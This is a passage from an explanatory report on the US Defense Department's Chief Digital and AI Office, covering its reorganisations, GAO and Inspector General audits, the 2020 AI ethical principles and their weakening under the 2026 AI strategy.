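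Hicks approved the charter on 18 November 2024, four days after the evaluation came out. The charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), canceled the 2018 memorandum that had created the JAIC and made the CDAO the Chief Data Officer as well. It also changed the disputed wording to say that the CDAO would create "digital services", such as software, data and technical guidance, and help others use infrastructure.

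The charter allowed the CDAO to issue policy for the whole department after consulting the affected offices. The services had to coordinate with the CDAO on related matters, but they kept control of their own AI budgets. The CDAO could only advise the CIO, who certified spending on information technology. It still lacked the power over budgets that RAND had suggested for the JAIC in 2019.

### An AI workforce the department could not count

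In December 2023 GAO reported that the department could not fully identify which of its people worked on AI or which posts required AI skills. The department had described the types of AI jobs it needed but had not marked those jobs in its personnel records, set up a qualification program or decided who should do either. As a result, it could not count its AI specialists or forecast how many it would need.

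The department partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations. In August 2024 it planned to finish marking the jobs by September 2026 and to complete the wider work by March 2027, but said it needed more money. GAO had received no further information by September 2025, and all three recommendations remained open. The department had made AI talent a priority in 2018, but neither the JAIC nor the CDAO had solved this problem by 2025.

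### The move under research and engineering

In 2025 current and former officials told DefenseScoop, a trade publication, that many senior leaders and technical staff had left the CDAO in recent months. The office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until 14 August, when Hicks's successor in that post, Steve Feinberg, placed it under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

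Feinberg wanted one official to oversee AI from strategy to use, with closer links between researchers and the forces and clearer funding for the largest AI platforms. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the adoption of commercial AI and carry out the White House's AI Action Plan. The move also ended Hicks's 2022 division of work, which gave early development to research and engineering and later adoption to the CDAO.

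Critics thought the office would lose influence. General Shanahan, who had supported the 2022 merger, said the change signaled to the forces that AI "isn't a priority", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025). He also worried about the office's links with the combatant commands, which had tested its technology. Michael Horowitz, a former defense policy official, thought the department had been too slow, and said success would depend on whether the services had already adopted enough AI to manage without a powerful central office. Another former official saw a possible benefit if the change meant AI was becoming a normal part of the department's work.

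The critics' concern had a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit had also reported to research and engineering, and senior officials said this had "impeded its influence", according to the Congressional Research Service. In the fiscal 2024 NDAA, Congress required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, argued that the move had made AI more prominent. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office no longer had to run its own business administration and could concentrate on delivering tools. It was leading seven priority projects and had already launched one, GenAI.mil, which gave the department's staff access to Google's Gemini model. The launch shows that the office could still deliver a widely available tool, but not that the move sped up delivery.

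The department also separated the jobs of CDAO and Chief Data Officer, which Hicks had combined in the charter. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in March 2026 the department named Gavin Kliger, who had worked on the administration's cost-cutting program, Chief Data Officer. Cameron Stanley was the CDAO at the time.

### Breaking up Advana

Advana was an important test of the merger because it was supposed to supply the data that AI projects needed. It grew from a tool for the Comptroller into the department's largest analytics platform and took in key parts of the JAIC's Joint Common Foundation. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to separate Advana's financial data from a new War Data Platform for combat and intelligence. The department divided the system into three programs. Mapes explained that Advana had collected many users and tools, some of which did not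 serve the whole department.

An Inspector General audit, which MeriTalk reported in 2026, found weak controls over Advana's connections to other systems and over user access. Of the 387 source systems, the CDAO had connected 78 without first agreeing on how to share their data. It also lacked checks to ensure that incoming data was accurate and complete, and the auditors warned that errors or gaps could lead leaders to make poor decisions. Of 29 users with special access, 26 had received it without accurate and complete request forms.

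Officials said they had not thought the federal security standards applied to every system, and cited staff turnover and shortages. They accepted two of the 12 recommendations and rejected ten, including one to arrange the 78 missing agreements immediately. Over the next two years, they planned to use such agreements only where a system had unusual requirements.

In September 2026 the department announced that the War Data Platform had received a clean audit opinion on its financial controls, Newsroom America reported. The Inspector General's criticism of the connections concerned non-financial systems, so the two findings do not conflict.

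### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Stanley said the name showed where the department was going and that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programs and contracts would continue.

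The order did not change AI laws or mark a technical breakthrough. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities, and that some experts called the government's term more aspirational than accurate.

The office also began redesigning its website. Earlier in 2026, the site listed nine CDAO leaders, including the directors of the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System. By late November, the leadership page named only Stanley and Mapes, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

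The most important vacancy was the post of Maven director. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations, and its use had grown quickly during 2026. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the program and that several other senior posts were empty. The department's spokespeople would not say who was in charge.

Savan Kong, a former senior technology official at the department, accepted that new teams reorganize. But he and others argued that Congress, companies and the troops who use these tools need to know who is responsible for them. Some names may have been missing only temporarily, because the office was still changing its website that week, but that does not explain why the department declined to name the Maven director when a reporter asked.

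## The AI ethical principles and what became of them, 2018 to 2026

The CDAO also took over the JAIC's job of putting the department's AI Ethical Principles into practice. In July 2018, a month after the JAIC's founding, Defense Secretary James Mattis had asked the Defense Innovation Board to draft the principles. The Board, which had earlier proposed a central AI office, reported on 31 October 2019 after 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings, according to Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019). Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, adopted a revised version in February 2020.

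### How the Board drafted them

The Defense Innovation Board consulted more than 100 experts, including prize-winning AI researchers, retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It held public sessions at two universities and received almost 200 pages of comments. It also tested its draft in a tabletop exercise and a classified session, according to its *AI Principles*.

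The law of war already covered any weapon that used AI, and a 2012 directive covered autonomy in weapons, but not AI as such or its uses outside weapons. The Board wanted principles for both combat and office uses. It compared AI to civil engineering, where people built bridges and had many accidents before the field became a profession with recognized duties. Its model of a safety culture was the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had sailed for more than five decades without a reactor accident.

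The Board said it did not intend to restrict the department's capabilities. It made 12 recommendations for putting the principles into practice, which Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* described as non-binding. Four of them gave work to the JAIC:

- advise the Secretary on how to make the principles official and lasting
- sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that mature, low-risk tools could move quickly and others would get more scrutiny
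- assess whether the department was applying the principles properly
- hold a yearly conference on AI safety

The other eight covered a senior steering committee, engineering, training, testing, reliability benchmarks and research.

### The five principles

Esper kept the Board's five headings but changed the text under each one. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* announced the result on 24 February 2020, although a later memorandum dates the adoption to 21 February.

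| Principle | The Board's proposal | The adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings should use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for AI's development, deployment, use and outcomes | Department personnel will use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for AI's development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | The department should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | The department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
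| Traceable | Technical experts should understand how the AI works and was built, with methods, data sources and documents open to audit | Relevant personnel will have that understanding |
| Reliable | Systems should have a defined area of use, with tests of safety, security and robustness throughout their life | AI will have defined uses, with tests of safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life |
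| Governable | Systems should detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and allow "human or automated" shutdown if they show unintended "escalatory or other behavior" | AI will detect and avoid unintended consequences, with an ability to disengage or shut down systems that show unintended behavior |

The adopted text was firmer in one respect. The Board had offered goals and wrote "should", while Esper wrote "will".

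However, Esper removed responsibility for "outcomes" from the principle on human judgment. Under the Board's wording, an officer who followed every procedure would still have been responsible if an AI system picked the wrong target. Responsibility for "use" may cover that case too, but less clearly. Both versions call for "appropriate" levels of judgment without defining them, and neither requires a person to approve each decision a system makes.

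Esper dropped two details from the Board's wording on switching systems off. The first was a mention of escalation, as when a system answers an enemy's move with a stronger one and worsens a crisis. The adopted wording still covers this because it applies to all unintended behavior. The second was the phrase "human or automated," which described how a system could be stopped. That phrase would have allowed a purely automatic cutoff, and the adopted wording doesn't specify a method, so neither version guarantees that a person can switch the system off.

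The Board wanted technical experts to understand a system. The adopted text extends this to "relevant personnel", which could include the people who operate it. The adopted text also replaces "robustness" with "effectiveness", which puts less emphasis on whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

### The JAIC's first steps

Esper's department made the JAIC the focal point for coordinating the work. The center already had working groups that gathered advice from the services and AI experts. It also tested a training course called Responsible AI Champions. But an audit published that summer found that the center had taken few steps toward wider rules for AI projects.

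The Defense Innovation Unit, which was separate from the JAIC, began applying the principles to commercial technology in March 2020. According to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, the unit tried out methods in several AI prototypes and in November 2021 published guidelines for its prototyping and purchasing programs.

The principles also had some influence abroad. According to the Air Education and Training Command, Michael Horowitz, then a defense policy official, said NATO's AI principles were "very similar" to the department's. He credited American leadership with driving such policies among partner countries.

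### The 2021 memorandum and its council

Deputy Secretary Hicks reaffirmed the principles on 26 May 2021 in a Department of Defense (2021) memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. She applied them to all the department's AI "of any scale", for combat or business. She then set six "tenets" for putting them into practice, under the name Responsible AI:

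- governance: oversight and clear accountability, both in each service or agency and across the department
- warfighter trust: training, testing, real-time monitoring and feedback from users
- product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and policies for managing risk from purchase onward
- requirements validation: Responsible AI in the formal statements of what a new system must do
- ecosystem: cooperation with allies, universities and companies
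- workforce: recruiting and training people who understand Responsible AI

Hicks made the JAIC the coordinator and created a Responsible AI Working Council under its director. The services, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and a dozen other offices each had 14 days to name a representative at the rank of colonel or its civilian equivalent. Members included lawyers, testers, privacy officials and a representative of the Inspector General's office. The other combatant commands did not have to send anyone, but the JAIC could admit them.

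These orders mostly required offices to attend meetings and write papers. The council had to produce recommendations on purchasing within 120 days, a full plan within 150 days and a proposal on skills by October. Hicks did not require a project to pass a Responsible AI review before the forces could use it, and she set no penalty for ignoring the tenets.

Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's later review, told NPR that the document was "not a department instruction" but that the department had signaled it "should be implemented". In her view, the tenets were not rules, although people building AI in the department understood them to be important (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

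### The 2022 pathway and the voluntary toolkit

The full plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, appeared in June 2022, about eight months after Hicks's deadline. It divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", arranged them under the six tenets and assigned each to particular offices. According to GAO, the CDAO would provide guidance and policy, while the services and agencies would do most of the work and find the staff and money for it themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing leaders for their Responsible AI work.

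The pathway thus gave offices specific duties, but the CDAO depended on the services to carry them out, as the JAIC had before it.

In November 2023 the CDAO released a Responsible AI Toolkit. Breaking Defense described it as essentially an interactive checklist that takes program managers through the relevant laws, regulations, ethics and good practice. The department also put it online for the public.

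A team works through six steps, whose initials spell SHIELD. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists them as setting foundations, turning principles into concrete measures ("hone operationalizations"), improving the design, evaluating its status, logging decisions and monitoring the system in use. Along the way, the team writes "statements of concern", short factual sentences that each identify a risk, and plans how to reduce that risk. A separate guide helps the team find sources of risk.

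The CDAO called this a "voluntary process", so a program manager could skip it. The toolkit also did not replace existing rules. Teams still needed the usual approval to use open-source software from its list of tools, according to the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*. A later version for generative AI, which produces text or images, added 33 tools and a guide to help users decide whether they needed the technology.

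### What compliance would look like

Suppose the Army buys software that estimates how many flying hours a helicopter's gearbox has left.

To meet the "responsible" principle, the Army would name the officer who decides whether each aircraft flies. That officer could ground a helicopter that the software rated as safe. The officer could also overrule a warning, but would have to look at the evidence first and give a reason.

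The equitable principle applies here too, because data on machines can be biased. If most of the repair records came from desert bases, the software might underestimate corrosion on the coast, and crews there would face more danger. The developers would compare its errors base by base and collect more records where it did badly. Their "statement of concern," as the toolkit calls it, might read, "The training data include few aircraft from coastal bases."

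For the traceable principle, they would record the data sources, the model version and every estimate the model made. Investigators could then reconstruct why the model had missed a cracked gear. Mechanics would also need to know what an estimate of "40 hours" means and how uncertain it is.

To show that the software was reliable, the Army would first specify which helicopter and which gearbox it was for. Testers would compare its estimates with the condition of gearboxes that mechanics had taken apart, and repeat the comparison after every update. Using it on another helicopter would require new tests.

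Under the governable principle, the Army would keep checking the estimates against routine inspections. If the errors grew too large, the maintenance chief would switch the software off and return to the fixed repair schedule. This would work only if the unit still had the staff and spare parts to follow that schedule.

The principles do not set the number of failures the software may miss or the size of error that should lead to a shutdown. The Army would have to choose those limits. Another service could choose much looser ones for a similar tool and still say it complied.

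### Vague principles or a basis for trust

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, made a similar criticism when the department adopted the principles. She worried that they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", a way to look ethical without changing much, and said the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported that arms control advocates wanted stronger restrictions. The Board itself had complained that many earlier sets of AI principles "generated more questions than answers" about the limits on using AI.

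The department replied that the principles would help it adopt AI faster. General Shanahan said that the nation that successfully put AI principles into practice would "lead in AI for many years", according to the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*. According to the 2022 pathway, people hesitate to use systems they do not trust, and Responsible AI would overcome that hesitation. Radha Plumb, a later head of the CDAO, similarly said the generative AI toolkit would help the department deploy new tools rapidly.

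The argument is plausible, since a mechanic who has seen the gearbox software pass a fair test is more likely to use it. But that trust comes from the testing, and under the principles, each project decides how strict its tests should be.

There is little evidence of how the guidance affected adoption. Hicks said that the department's work on trustworthy AI had made its AI "more resilient and effective than ever", the Department of Defense reported. But AI improved greatly everywhere in those years, so her statement does not show how much the guidance contributed. A better test would compare projects that followed the guidance with similar ones that did not.

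The criticism about enforcement is stronger than the one about vagueness. Principles that must cover both payroll software and drones are hard to word narrowly, and the department could have added precise rules for each kind of system. Instead, it mostly produced plans, training and a voluntary checklist.

### GAO's review of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the department was carrying out Responsible AI. It surveyed ten services, agencies and commands between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically and "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own.

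Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps toward specific oversight activities. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. It also reported that seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other three did not know.

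Six respondents said they had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not. The six teams may have looked harder for risks, so their projects were not necessarily more dangerous. Finding no risk in a targeting system does not show that the system is safe. Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so gaps in their monitoring plans may matter less.

GAO warned that ten projects could not represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and expected the true number to be higher.

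Respondents also described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their commercial models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Without that information, the Air Force would find it hard to meet the traceable principle.

Central coordination was also weak. CDAO officials acknowledged that the Working Council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four services or agencies told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from others while building its own oversight. The council still had no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet,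 and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had permission to fill ten posts, including one for an ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials did not expect to fill the rest while the CDAO was reorganizing. In April 2026, almost four years after the pathway came out, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still unfinished.

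GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staff and cooperation.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth changed the meaning of Responsible AI on 9 January 2026 in a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he barred AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and told the department to use models whose makers do not restrict lawful military uses.

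He gave the CDAO 90 days to set standards for judging a model's objectivity, and gave the purchasing office 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. In October, the department's head of contracting policy issued guidance on President Trump's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

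Hegseth neither mentioned the five principles nor canceled them, though Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) took the strategy as an end to ethics. The "any lawful use" terms do not contradict the principles either, because the terms limit what a company may forbid, while the principles govern how the department uses AI. Even when a contract allows every lawful use, an officer must still exercise appropriate judgment and care.

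The conflict is over testing, because Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test each one for every intended use. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department had to remove obstacles, and created a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. The five principles come from a Secretary's memorandum, not a law, so the board could waive requirements based only on them. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

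The principles formally remained in force in late 2026. GAO's October review treated them as current policy and defined Responsible AI as the way the department carries them out. But Hegseth had ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy, and the CDAO's policy staff told GAO that they planned to write new policies or adjust old ones. GAO conducted its survey before he issued the strategy, so the answers do not show whether projects have tested their systems less since then.
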